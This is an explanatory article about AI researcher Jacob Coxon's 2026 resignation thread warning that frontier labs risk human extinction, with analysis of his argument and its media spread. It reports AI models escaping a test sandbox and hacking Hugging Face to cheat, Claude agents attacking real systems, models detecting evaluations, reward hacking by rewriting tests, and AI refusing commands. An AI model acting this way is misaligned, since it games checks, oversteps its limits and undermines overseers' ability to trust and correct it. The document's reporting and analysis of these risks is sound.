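# Jacob Coxon's 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone

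## Who Jacob Coxon is and what the warning was about

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on the social network X. He had spent the previous three years helping to train AI models, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. His central claim was that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, that the people building it "earnestly believe" this, and that both companies were racing ahead anyway. Revkin (2026) reproduced the full text the same evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Five days later the blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views.

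The warning was a thread of linked posts by one author, with no co-signers. People sometimes mistakenly call it an open letter, probably partly because employees of several AI companies had published an open letter six weeks earlier.

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge before going into AI, according to Booth's TIME interview, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He joined OpenAI in July 2023, according to TechSpot (2026). At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely deployed models. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for prioritizing safety more than its rivals, and left within months.

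Coxon was not a safety researcher, but at OpenAI he had co-written a paper on a related subject, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), about how to see what goes on inside a language model. A model's behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical connections, and it is usually hard to tell which of them produce a given behaviour. Coxon and his co-authors trained models in which most of the connections are zero, then removed everything that a simple task did not need. What remained was roughly 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model with a similar pretraining score. The tasks were simple, and the work is a long way from explaining how a frontier model works. Still, it gives some background to the thread's last post, in which Coxon asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of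 its mind".

The Free Press Journal also reports that Coxon switched from training models to researching their safety a week before he resigned. In the thread, he mentioned only pretraining.

Coxon told Booth that he left because he had come to think that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he feared what the labs would build over the next few years, but did not think that existing systems could end civilisation. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported him as saying that he was leaving the industry altogether. He next hoped to explain to people what the coming world might look like, in work similar to that of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

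### What frontier labs build

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. They train a model, test it and sell access to it, often while already working on a stronger one. On the day Coxon resigned, for example, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. Nolan (2026) reported this in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

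A model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in passages from a very large body of text. If a passage runs "water boils at a hundred" and the next word is "degrees", the training program calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "degrees". A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words. The model picks up the rules of grammar and chemistry without anyone writing them in, because they improve its predictions.

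After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of what outsiders think of as safety work happens in these later stages. A pretraining researcher mostly tries to make the underlying model more capable.

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running code, and the program carries it out and passes back the result. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or someone stops it. Labs can run many agents at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Coxon told Booth that the acceleration was easiest to see in mathematics.

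Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In July 2026, alignment failed while OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, but they broke out of the environment that should have isolated them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test.

Anthropic's incidents are a less clear example. Gonzales describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, after a mistake had left the exercises connected to the open internet. In one, the model uploaded a malicious software package that ended up on 15 outside systems. When Anthropic later re-ran the situation and told the model plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped. Whoever set up the exercises was partly at fault. But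 Anthropic also found that its models had explained away signs that the targets were real, and a better-aligned model would presumably have stopped to check.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Nobody has built such a system. It would outdo the best people at mathematics, breaking into computer networks and running a large company, for example, so beating every mathematician to a famous proof would not be enough to qualify. Coxon expected systems of roughly this kind soon.

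Coxon said "soon" because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. For example, a model might find a way to get the same pretraining result with half the computing power. The lab could use the computing power it saved to train a stronger successor, which could then find the next improvement. Labs already use agents for parts of this work. Coxon feared that they would hand over more and more of it, and that capabilities would therefore advance faster than anyone's ability to align the resulting models.

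### The two companies in September 2026

Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that a group of people quit OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. By September 2026 the companies were direct competitors, each also trying to stay ahead of Chinese developers, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and its listing had slipped towards 2027. A company that goes public in the United States has to tell investors about its risks, so both had to decide how to describe a possible catastrophe in a share prospectus.

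Meanwhile, AI was doing a growing share of the research at both companies. Executives at both hoped that stronger models would work out how to make later models safe, which gives a lab a safety argument for building the stronger model first. But two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

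The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had given Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall in its Summer 2026 safety index. Each got a D+ on existential safety, which is roughly how well a company is prepared to keep its technology from causing a human catastrophe. The grades are a campaigning group's judgements of policies and disclosures, and are weak evidence of how any particular model behaves. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

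### Earlier warnings

Other insiders had publicly raised the risk of extinction before Coxon did in 2026. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement didn't commit its signers to any particular action, and Altman and Amodei went on building AI.

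Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike's team worked on how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to that problem, but Leike wrote that the team struggled to get what it needed. TIME reported that Altman thanked Leike and promised to do more, and that Leike went on to help lead alignment work at Anthropic. Leike's complaint was about one company's priorities, so moving to a rival made sense. Coxon made the same move two years later, then decided that Anthropic was in the race too.

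Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned from the company in February 2026. The team's work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes a farewell full of poetry that warned of a world "in peril". Apart from this, Anthropic had largely avoided the public criticism that departing staff aimed at OpenAI.

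On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

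The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by the time Coxon resigned. Pachocki also signed. A day after the letter's release, thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. Coxon called the two companies irresponsible, which a letter they could endorse would not have done, and added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

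Coxon's job also set him apart. Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, and many of the other prominent researchers who left with public warnings had worked on safety too. Coxon had spent his three years making models more capable, and Booth read the resignation as a sign that the worry had spread beyond the safety teams. Coxon's background made him a better witness to how fast the models were improving than to how hard they would be to align.

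## What the thread said, post by post

Coxon's seven posts come to about 340 words. He began by accusing two companies, then explained why they behave as they do, and ended with a request to the people who work there.

### The seven posts

In one post, Coxon announced his resignation, mentioned his three years of pretraining research, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He did not say how much of the three years he had spent at each company. In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview from the following day, he said he had been at Anthropic for four months.

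Anthropic would hardly have disputed where it was heading. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It said that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement and might never do so, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for and might make humans more likely to lose control. Coxon disagreed about whether a company that believes this can responsibly carry on.

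In the second post, Coxon predicted that the labs would build superhuman systems. Before long, these could "hack anything", "revolutionize any field overnight" and gain power and resources of their own. He wrote that everyone had seen progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing, but he gave no examples. A reader in September 2026 could easily have supplied some for hacking and mathematics, but it is less clear what progress he had in mind on power and resources. "Anything", "any field" and "overnight" also go far beyond what any system had done by then, so recent progress supports the direction of the prediction better than its extent.

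In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Most newspapers quoted this sentence. Coxon denied that it was marketing, though critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers downplay the danger in the press, choosing their words "to sound sensible", but express fear in private.

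Coxon attributed the belief to "the people building AI", which could mean all of them, most of them or a handful of leaders. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) used "some working on AI development", and softened "kill us all" to a threat to human life. A few named researchers would be enough to show that some builders believe the claim, but showing that most do would take a survey.

Coxon ended that post with his own judgement: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." He did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or research on dangerous viruses, so readers had to take the ranking on trust.

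In the fourth post, Coxon answers the objection that people who really believed this would stop. He says many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he says, understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first despite the risk.

The third post says that the people building AI "earnestly" believe it could kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with his answer that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. He probably meant that someone can agree, when asked, that AI could kill everyone and still go to work as though it couldn't. But then the earnest believers would mostly be at Anthropic, along with some senior people at OpenAI, a narrower group than most readers would have pictured.

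In the fifth post, Coxon made the thread's central moral argument. His colleagues used the word "endgame" for the approach to self-improving models. He called entering it a "hubristic gamble" that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace messaging program). He added that anyone who tries to solve alignment as fast as possible should first have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

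These are separate objections. The first is that a private company would be deciding for everyone, which would be a problem even if the odds were good. The second is about how sure the decision-maker has to be. A government that took over the project and ran it just as fast would answer only the first objection.

In the sixth post, Coxon wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination". He counted the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, meaning an AI accident bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, and thought it had made agreements between American labs on pacing more viable. He was gloomier about other countries. He wrote that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

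Coxon said a ban might prove necessary, but did not quite call for one. He did not say who would impose it, how long it would last or how anyone would measure an improvement in capabilities. Taken literally, the ban would let companies keep selling the models they already had.

Coxon addressed the last post to researchers at the labs and asked them to think about what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is short for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that labs generally use after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the scoring, but a model can find ways to score well that they never intended.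 For example, a coding model might rewrite the test its code was supposed to pass. If developers could not see how a superintelligent model was getting its scores, they might not find out what it had learned until it acted on it.

Coxon's final question was whether researchers should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment "to call for different conditions". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported this as a call for other staff to rethink their work. Coxon had just resigned, but he did not ask anyone else to do the same.

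### The argument in numbered steps

Coxon wrote a resignation announcement and left his reasoning partly implicit. Put in order, with the unstated parts filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will soon be superhuman. They will be able to hack anything, transform any field very quickly, and gain power and resources. (Prediction)
2. The people building AI believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and senior people admit more fear in private than in the press. (Report of what others believe)
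3. No other human activity is as dangerous. (Coxon's own estimate of the risk, and so mostly a prediction)
4. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build self-improving superintelligence anyway. Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, and people at Anthropic believe that nobody else would act responsibly. (Report of what the companies do and what their staff believe)
5. Labs could start training a superintelligence before anyone rigorously understands its mind. (Prediction, implied by the question in the last post)
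6. Nobody should take such a gamble without extraordinary confidence that there is no better course, and a private company should not be the one to launch it. (Moral judgement)
7. There may well be a better course. American labs could agree on pacing, and costly measures such as a temporary ban might prevent a global race. (Prediction)
8. Therefore neither company is acting responsibly, and researchers at the labs should call for different conditions. (Conclusion, a moral judgement)

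Coxon's conclusion is about how companies behave, so the charge against them could hold even if AI turned out to be fairly safe. It would be enough that their leaders believed AI might kill everyone, went ahead, and had a better option. Suppose an engineer believes a new bridge could collapse, but opens it because a rival firm was about to open a worse one. The engineer has arguably behaved badly even if the bridge stands for a century.

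Coxon offered only two kinds of evidence that the danger is real, and a member of the public deciding whether to be afraid needs more. The first was the speed of recent progress, which is evidence that AI systems will be powerful but leaves open whether they will turn on anyone. The second was the fear of the people building them. Their fear is some evidence, since they see new models before anyone else does. But they work at a small number of companies and talk mostly to one another, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

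Anthropic's natural reply would be that there is no better course, because if it stopped and a less careful rival carried on, the world would face the same danger with worse people in charge of it. Coxon had described this reasoning himself, and he did not show that it was wrong. He countered that coordination had become more feasible since the summer. The charge of irresponsibility therefore depends heavily on how likely coordination is, which is a political question that a pretraining researcher has no special expertise in.

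This reply works less well against the objection about private companies. Even if Anthropic were right that it was the safest developer, it would still have chosen itself. A defender could answer that governments left the choice to companies by not regulating them, but this explains the situation better than it justifies it.

### What Coxon left out

Coxon gave no probability. "Could" covers both a 1% chance and a 60% chance, and people who agree that AI could kill everyone may disagree enormously about what to do. In a reply that paddo quotes, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade.

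He was writing about systems that would "soon" exist, and did not call existing models deadly. He also did not treat extinction as certain, and his optimism about coordination would make little sense if he had.

The thread's biggest gap is that Coxon never described how people would die. He came closest in the second post, which mentioned systems that can hack anything and acquire real power. To kill eight billion people, a system that had gained power would still need a means of killing on that scale, a reason to use it, and enough time before anyone stopped it. Coxon may have thought the details were unknowable, or he may have assumed that his readers at the labs had heard such scenarios before, though most people who read the thread had not.

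Coxon also named no executives, cited no documents and described no incident he had witnessed inside either company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he was not exposing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman also noted in CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the warnings were not new. The private conversations are the only part that required an insider to report, and outsiders have no direct way to check them without names or quotations.

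According to The Next Web, Coxon's complaint was that safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it. He did not say the work was fake. He also suggested nothing that people outside the labs could do. In Fortune (2026), a reporter who covers AI every day complained that another doomsday post had left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

### What Coxon added in interviews

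Coxon gave some of the missing details in interviews over the next few days. The Wall Street Journal published one on the evening of the thread, and To Vima republished it. He then spoke to Axios, TIME, WIRED, CNN and CBS.

He gave the Journal a much nearer date than the end of the decade. He said the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. The two dates are compatible because he was talking about losing control, which could happen years before anyone died of it, or without anyone dying at all. The mood inside the labs seems to have been similar. To Vima reports that he described colleagues talking of "crunchtime", and Gonzales reports that he told WIRED they called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

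He also told the Journal that once AI systems start to improve on their own, they could advance far enough to refuse commands. The thread had left out this step. Refusing commands is still far from causing extinction, because people can switch off a disobedient program unless it can prevent them. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, the film series in which a military AI starts a nuclear war. The comparison conveys what he feared but does not explain how a lab's model would reach that point.

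His most concrete addition was about testing. He told Axios that models that know when someone is testing them used to be science fiction, and were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The models also think about being tested. This makes it harder for labs to check a model before they release it. A lab might set up an imaginary company in which the model has a chance to commit fraud, watch what it does, and infer how it would behave in a real one. If the model can tell that the company is imaginary, its honesty there is much weaker evidence.

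Coxon gave no figures for how often this happens. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, so recognition alone does not show that the results are wrong. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, which can be dangerous. Anthropic at first said that in the hacking exercises that went wrong, its models had appeared to believe the real targets were simulated. Gonzales reports that the company conceded on 9 September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. In either case, developers have to work out what a model believed about its situation before they can interpret what it did.

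Coxon's later comments about Anthropic differed most clearly from the thread, where he had written that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Gonzales, he then told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

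These views are compatible. The Journal reported that Coxon had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but had come to think that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. On this view, a lab can work carefully and still be wrong to do the work. Coxon had not seen something go wrong at Anthropic, though someone who read only the first post would reasonably have assumed that he had.

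In the thread, he had reported without much comment that Anthropic's staff believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was more critical of this reason for racing when he spoke to Axios. He said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the pressure to race comes from inside the company, and Anthropic has more room to slow down than its staff think.

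In the interviews Coxon relied less on private conversations. When TIME asked him about a journalist's accusation of "doomer posting", he called the word "doomer" "kind of insane", according to Gizmodo, because anyone could check what the companies' chief executives had said in public. He similarly told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. In the thread he had stressed how carefully executives talk in public. These claims are compatible, since executives could easily admit the risk publicly in measured language and sound more frightened at work. The public statements are the better evidence because anyone can look them up.

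He became more specific about remedies and proposed a smaller first step. Gonzales reports that he suggested Anthropic and OpenAI begin by coordinating on restrictions on recursive self-improvement, perhaps followed by wider international agreements. Such a restriction would cover much less than a ban on improving capabilities, because the companies could presumably keep making better models as long as people did enough of the research. Coxon also remained enthusiastic about AI's potential in biology and medicine, which he had not mentioned in the thread.

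He also expanded on his Slack remark, telling the Journal that Anthropic's staff discuss their models' powerful capabilities in a Slack channel. He said it was "kind of insane" that this had to happen on engineers' MacBooks in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, as with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The comparison fits his complaint that private companies should not be in charge, but it sits poorly with his complaint about racing, since the Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany.

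According to Gizmodo, Coxon told WIRED that if AI did not get out of control, he might work for an auditing agency or another outside body that regulates AI companies or makes them more transparent.

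## How the warning spread, and how it was reported in Asia

Coxon published his first post at 8:04 pm US Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, when it was already Wednesday morning in Delhi and Beijing. Chinese articles therefore tend to date the thread to 9 September. The Indian news site South First published a report within six hours.

### The first two weeks

X gives each post a number that encodes when it appeared, so anyone can time the first night's posts to the minute. All times here are US Eastern.

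- 8 September, about 7:46 pm: The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive interview with Coxon, 18 minutes before the thread according to paddo.
- 8:04 pm: Coxon published the first of his seven posts.
- 9:27 pm: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct.
- 9 September, 1:27 am: Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also wrote that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, followed with a thread of his own at 2:18 am.
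- 9 September, daytime: Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented the story as three Anthropic researchers going public in one night.
- 9 September, evening: Coxon appeared on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360*. A writer at The Daily Wire complained that "this random guy" had been on nearly every TV station. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) had the Journal's reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, explain the story.
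- 10 September: NPR published an interview, Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). Coxon also spoke to the commentator Megyn Kelly, whose site ran *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).
- 12 and 13 September: Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

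On 15 September the critic Nathan Hamiel wrote in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) that he had not wanted to cover the story but it wasn't going away. On 23 September another critic, Torres, wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that AI safety had "officially gone mainstream", and attributed this to what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation.

### What 169 million views means

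The first post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* (Harding). Axios reported more than 115 million later that day, and Fortune reported more than 150 million on 10 September. A copy of the post in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million on 12 September. The count was 169 million on 13 September and still 169 million on 15 September, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*.

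About half of the week's views came by the end of the first morning, and growth had almost stopped by the weekend. Amodei's interview on 13 September kept the story in the news but brought few new viewers to the post.

A view means much less than a reader, because X counts one whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. People who scroll past are included, and one person can be counted several times. Some journalists missed this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote of "over 100 million accounts", and the description attached to an Associated Press report in Fortune gave the figure as 100 million people. By 15 September the post had 791,000 likes, or one for every 214 views. This ratio doesn't give the number of readers, since many people read posts without liking them, but it suggests that most of the views were casual.

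The figures also cover only the first post, in which Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The sentence about AI killing everyone was in the third post, and most people who came across it may well have read it in a headline.

### Why this resignation travelled further

According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Both had led safety teams, so they were arguably better placed than Coxon to talk about the risk.

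Paddo thinks the warning spread because current employees confirmed what Coxon said. When earlier employees left, their colleagues had mostly stayed silent, but Hubinger agreed with Coxon within an hour and a half and added a probability. The timing fits, since Hubinger replied early in the night when half the views came in. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. In London, City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* took its most alarming words from Hubinger.

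But prominent people may also have replied because the thread was already spreading. The view count at 9:27 pm would help to settle this, but nobody has published it. Paddo also counts Jakub Pachocki among those who confirmed the thread, though Pachocki's essay was two days older than the thread.

Coxon's phrases were short and frightening, and newspapers everywhere put "gambling with our lives" or "kill us all" in their headlines. Sharma's farewell was cryptic by comparison. Leike's line about "shiny products" was just as easy to quote, but his post got a small fraction of the attention, so Coxon's phrasing probably helped his warning spread but wasn't the only reason it did.

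The summer's hacking incidents had also given the public an example to think about. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active online in June and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and outside investigators showed in August that the incidents had been much worse than that account suggested. Leike and Sharma had no comparable example to cite, but Coxon could mention the attack on Hugging Face briefly and expect many readers to know about it.

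Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who resent AI companies over electricity bills may be more willing to believe other bad things about them. But this link is a guess, because none of these polls included a question about extinction.

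Planned press contact partly explains how the warning began to spread. The Journal had its story ready before the thread appeared, and paddo reports that three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. However, Geoffrey Hinton also arranged a newspaper interview when he left Google in 2023, and nothing on this scale followed. Coxon's television appearances came too late to account for the first 86 million views.

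The repost figures suggest that another factor helped Coxon's post spread. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's had 164,000 after five days, or one for every 1,030 views. The numbers are rounded and cover different periods, but the gap is large. Either accounts with very large followings shared Coxon's post, or X's recommendation software showed it to far more people than ordinary sharing would have reached.

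Lichtenberg also describes how an information cascade could have amplified all this. In a cascade, the first few people to see a claim find it convincing and share it. Later people see how many others have shared it, reasonably take that as evidence, and share it without weighing the claim themselves. Each share then looks like an independent judgement when it is mostly a copy of earlier ones. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is no reason to trust him more than Leike or Sharma.

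A combination of factors probably explains why the warning spread. The hacks had made the subject concrete, the Journal and a few well-placed accounts quickly brought readers to the thread, and Hubinger's reply made it much harder to dismiss. There is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

### Indian reports

South First published *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* at 11:06 am Indian time on 9 September 2026. The headline quoted Coxon's prediction but left out the words "the people building AI earnestly believe", so the prediction appeared to be his own. The synopsis underneath included those words and the question of why people who believed this were still building AI.

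NDTV, one of India's largest news broadcasters, called the resignation a bombshell and wrote that Coxon "went straight to X and lit a match". It quoted most of the thread word for word and included a comment by Hubinger that many shorter reports left out. Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

NDTV wrongly reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for three years, when he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. It also made his message sound more hopeless than it was by writing that he was not optimistic about the industry coordinating in time. In the thread, he was pessimistic mainly about a global race.

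Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’: Why this Anthropic researcher walked away* focused on control. Its introduction said Coxon warned that the companies "may not know how to control what comes next". It was also the most careful of the three about evidence, noting that outsiders cannot verify what executives say in private and that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Near the end, it offered to strip the warning of its "apocalyptic headline", although its own title used similar language.

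Neither NDTV nor Open Magazine quoted an Indian researcher or official. Their reports described a dispute among Americans and one Briton and did not discuss what India might do.

### Reports in China, Japan and South Korea

Much of the Chinese coverage began on WeChat, where specialist accounts post long articles that larger sites republish. One of the first was Yin's *Anthropic researcher resigns over fears of AGI going out of control: could cause human extinction within ten years* (2026), which the business and technology site Huxiu carried at 5:52 pm Beijing time on 9 September. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

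Yin put the claim that humans cannot control AI most bluntly. In the article's second paragraph, Yin wrote that Anthropic and its competitors are racing to build a system that "they themselves cannot control", which might escape control by the end of the decade and even destroy humanity.

Coxon wrote nothing so direct in the thread. The closest he came was the question in his last post about training a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind. In the Journal interview, though, he had said things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Yin reproduced a screenshot of the Journal's report, so the idea probably came from there. The Philadelphia Inquirer paraphrased him similarly, describing models that "could become too powerful for humans to control".

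Unlike the Inquirer, Yin left out the "could". "Cannot control" makes sense as a statement about a future superintelligence, since Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning one. But a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic has already lost control of Claude, which Coxon never claimed.

Yin also gave Coxon's comparison with the Manhattan Project its own section heading, and added that the bomb programme was under military control and strict security.

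Four hours later Huxiu carried a second piece from WeChat, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that the AI race is “betting the lives of all humanity”* (2026). It treated the story as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. As evidence it cited a change in Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026, according to the article, the company narrowed that promise, saying it would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

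A third article had the most alarming title, *Will AI kill all of humanity within ten years? Anthropic researcher issues the gravest warning yet*. Huxiu published it late on 9 September, and the news portal ifeng (2026) the next morning. The article is better than its title suggests. Like Booth, its author was struck that the alarm had spread beyond the safety teams to someone whose job was to speed up AI development and who now wanted to slow it down. The article included all seven posts in Chinese, so readers could check the title against the thread.

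On the afternoon of 10 September, ifeng carried a piece by the technology outlet ifanr, *Anthropic researcher's resignation floods feeds; seven AI heavyweights warn in four days: could AI wipe out humanity?* (2026). It opened with a Silicon Valley joke that people who quit ordinary technology jobs say they had a great time, while people who quit AI say they have looked into the abyss and are retiring to write poetry.

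Ifanr then listed seven insiders, with a quotation from each and links to the originals. At least four of the seven warnings belong to one event, since Hubinger, Turner and Marks were all responding to Coxon, so the list makes the alarm look broader than it was.

In Japan, the AI news site Ledge.ai published *Anthropic AI pretraining researcher resigns, criticises race for “self-improving superintelligence”* (2026) on 11 September, two days after the rush of coverage. The rest of the headline reports that a current alignment researcher who agrees with Coxon puts human extinction within ten years at over 10%. It is probably the most accurate headline discussed here, because it gets Coxon's job right, describes what he criticised, and attributes the probability to the person who gave it.

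On the morning of 10 September, The Korea Times, an English-language newspaper in South Korea, ran a report from the news agency AFP, *‘Gambling with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). It connected the resignation with the summer's hacks and Anthropic's coming stock-market debut. A "key facts" box above the article, where a hurried reader looks first, reports Hubinger as saying that "Anthropic estimates" the risk at more than 10%, but Hubinger had written "I personally think". The mistake presents one employee's guess as the company's official finding.

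### What changed between the thread and the headlines

Reports misstated the predicted date more often than any other detail. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", roughly four years away, while Hubinger's reply was about "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The two are easy to confuse in Chinese because 本十年 means "this decade" and 十年 means "ten years", so leaving out one character moves the deadline by about six years. Huxiu's page for the *Will AI kill all of humanity* article uses both versions, and the page's description, which looks automatically generated, also dates the resignation to September 2024.

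English-speaking editors made the same mistake, though they had nothing to translate. In Britain, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) has the wrong date inside the quotation marks, although the article itself quotes Coxon correctly. In the United States, Leong's headline was *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026).

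A small AI news site went further. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's 10% probability with Coxon's 2030 date and attributed both to Coxon, who had given no probability. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, so applying it to four makes the implied annual risk more than twice as high.

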